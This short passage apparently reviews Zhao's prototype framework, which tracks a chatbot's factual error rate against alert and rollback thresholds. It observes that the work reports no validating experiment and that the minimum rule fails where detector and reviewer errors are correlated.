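The prototype follows one chatbot from its documents to its operation. The chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, passing the 3% limit for an alert and the 4% limit for restoring the previous version. Zhao presents this as an illustration of the workflow and reports no experiment comparing the calculated scores with the measured performance of a combined system. An operator could use the framework to track evidence about detectors and reviewers, but would need to replace the minimum rule with joint measurements wherever their errors might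 be related.
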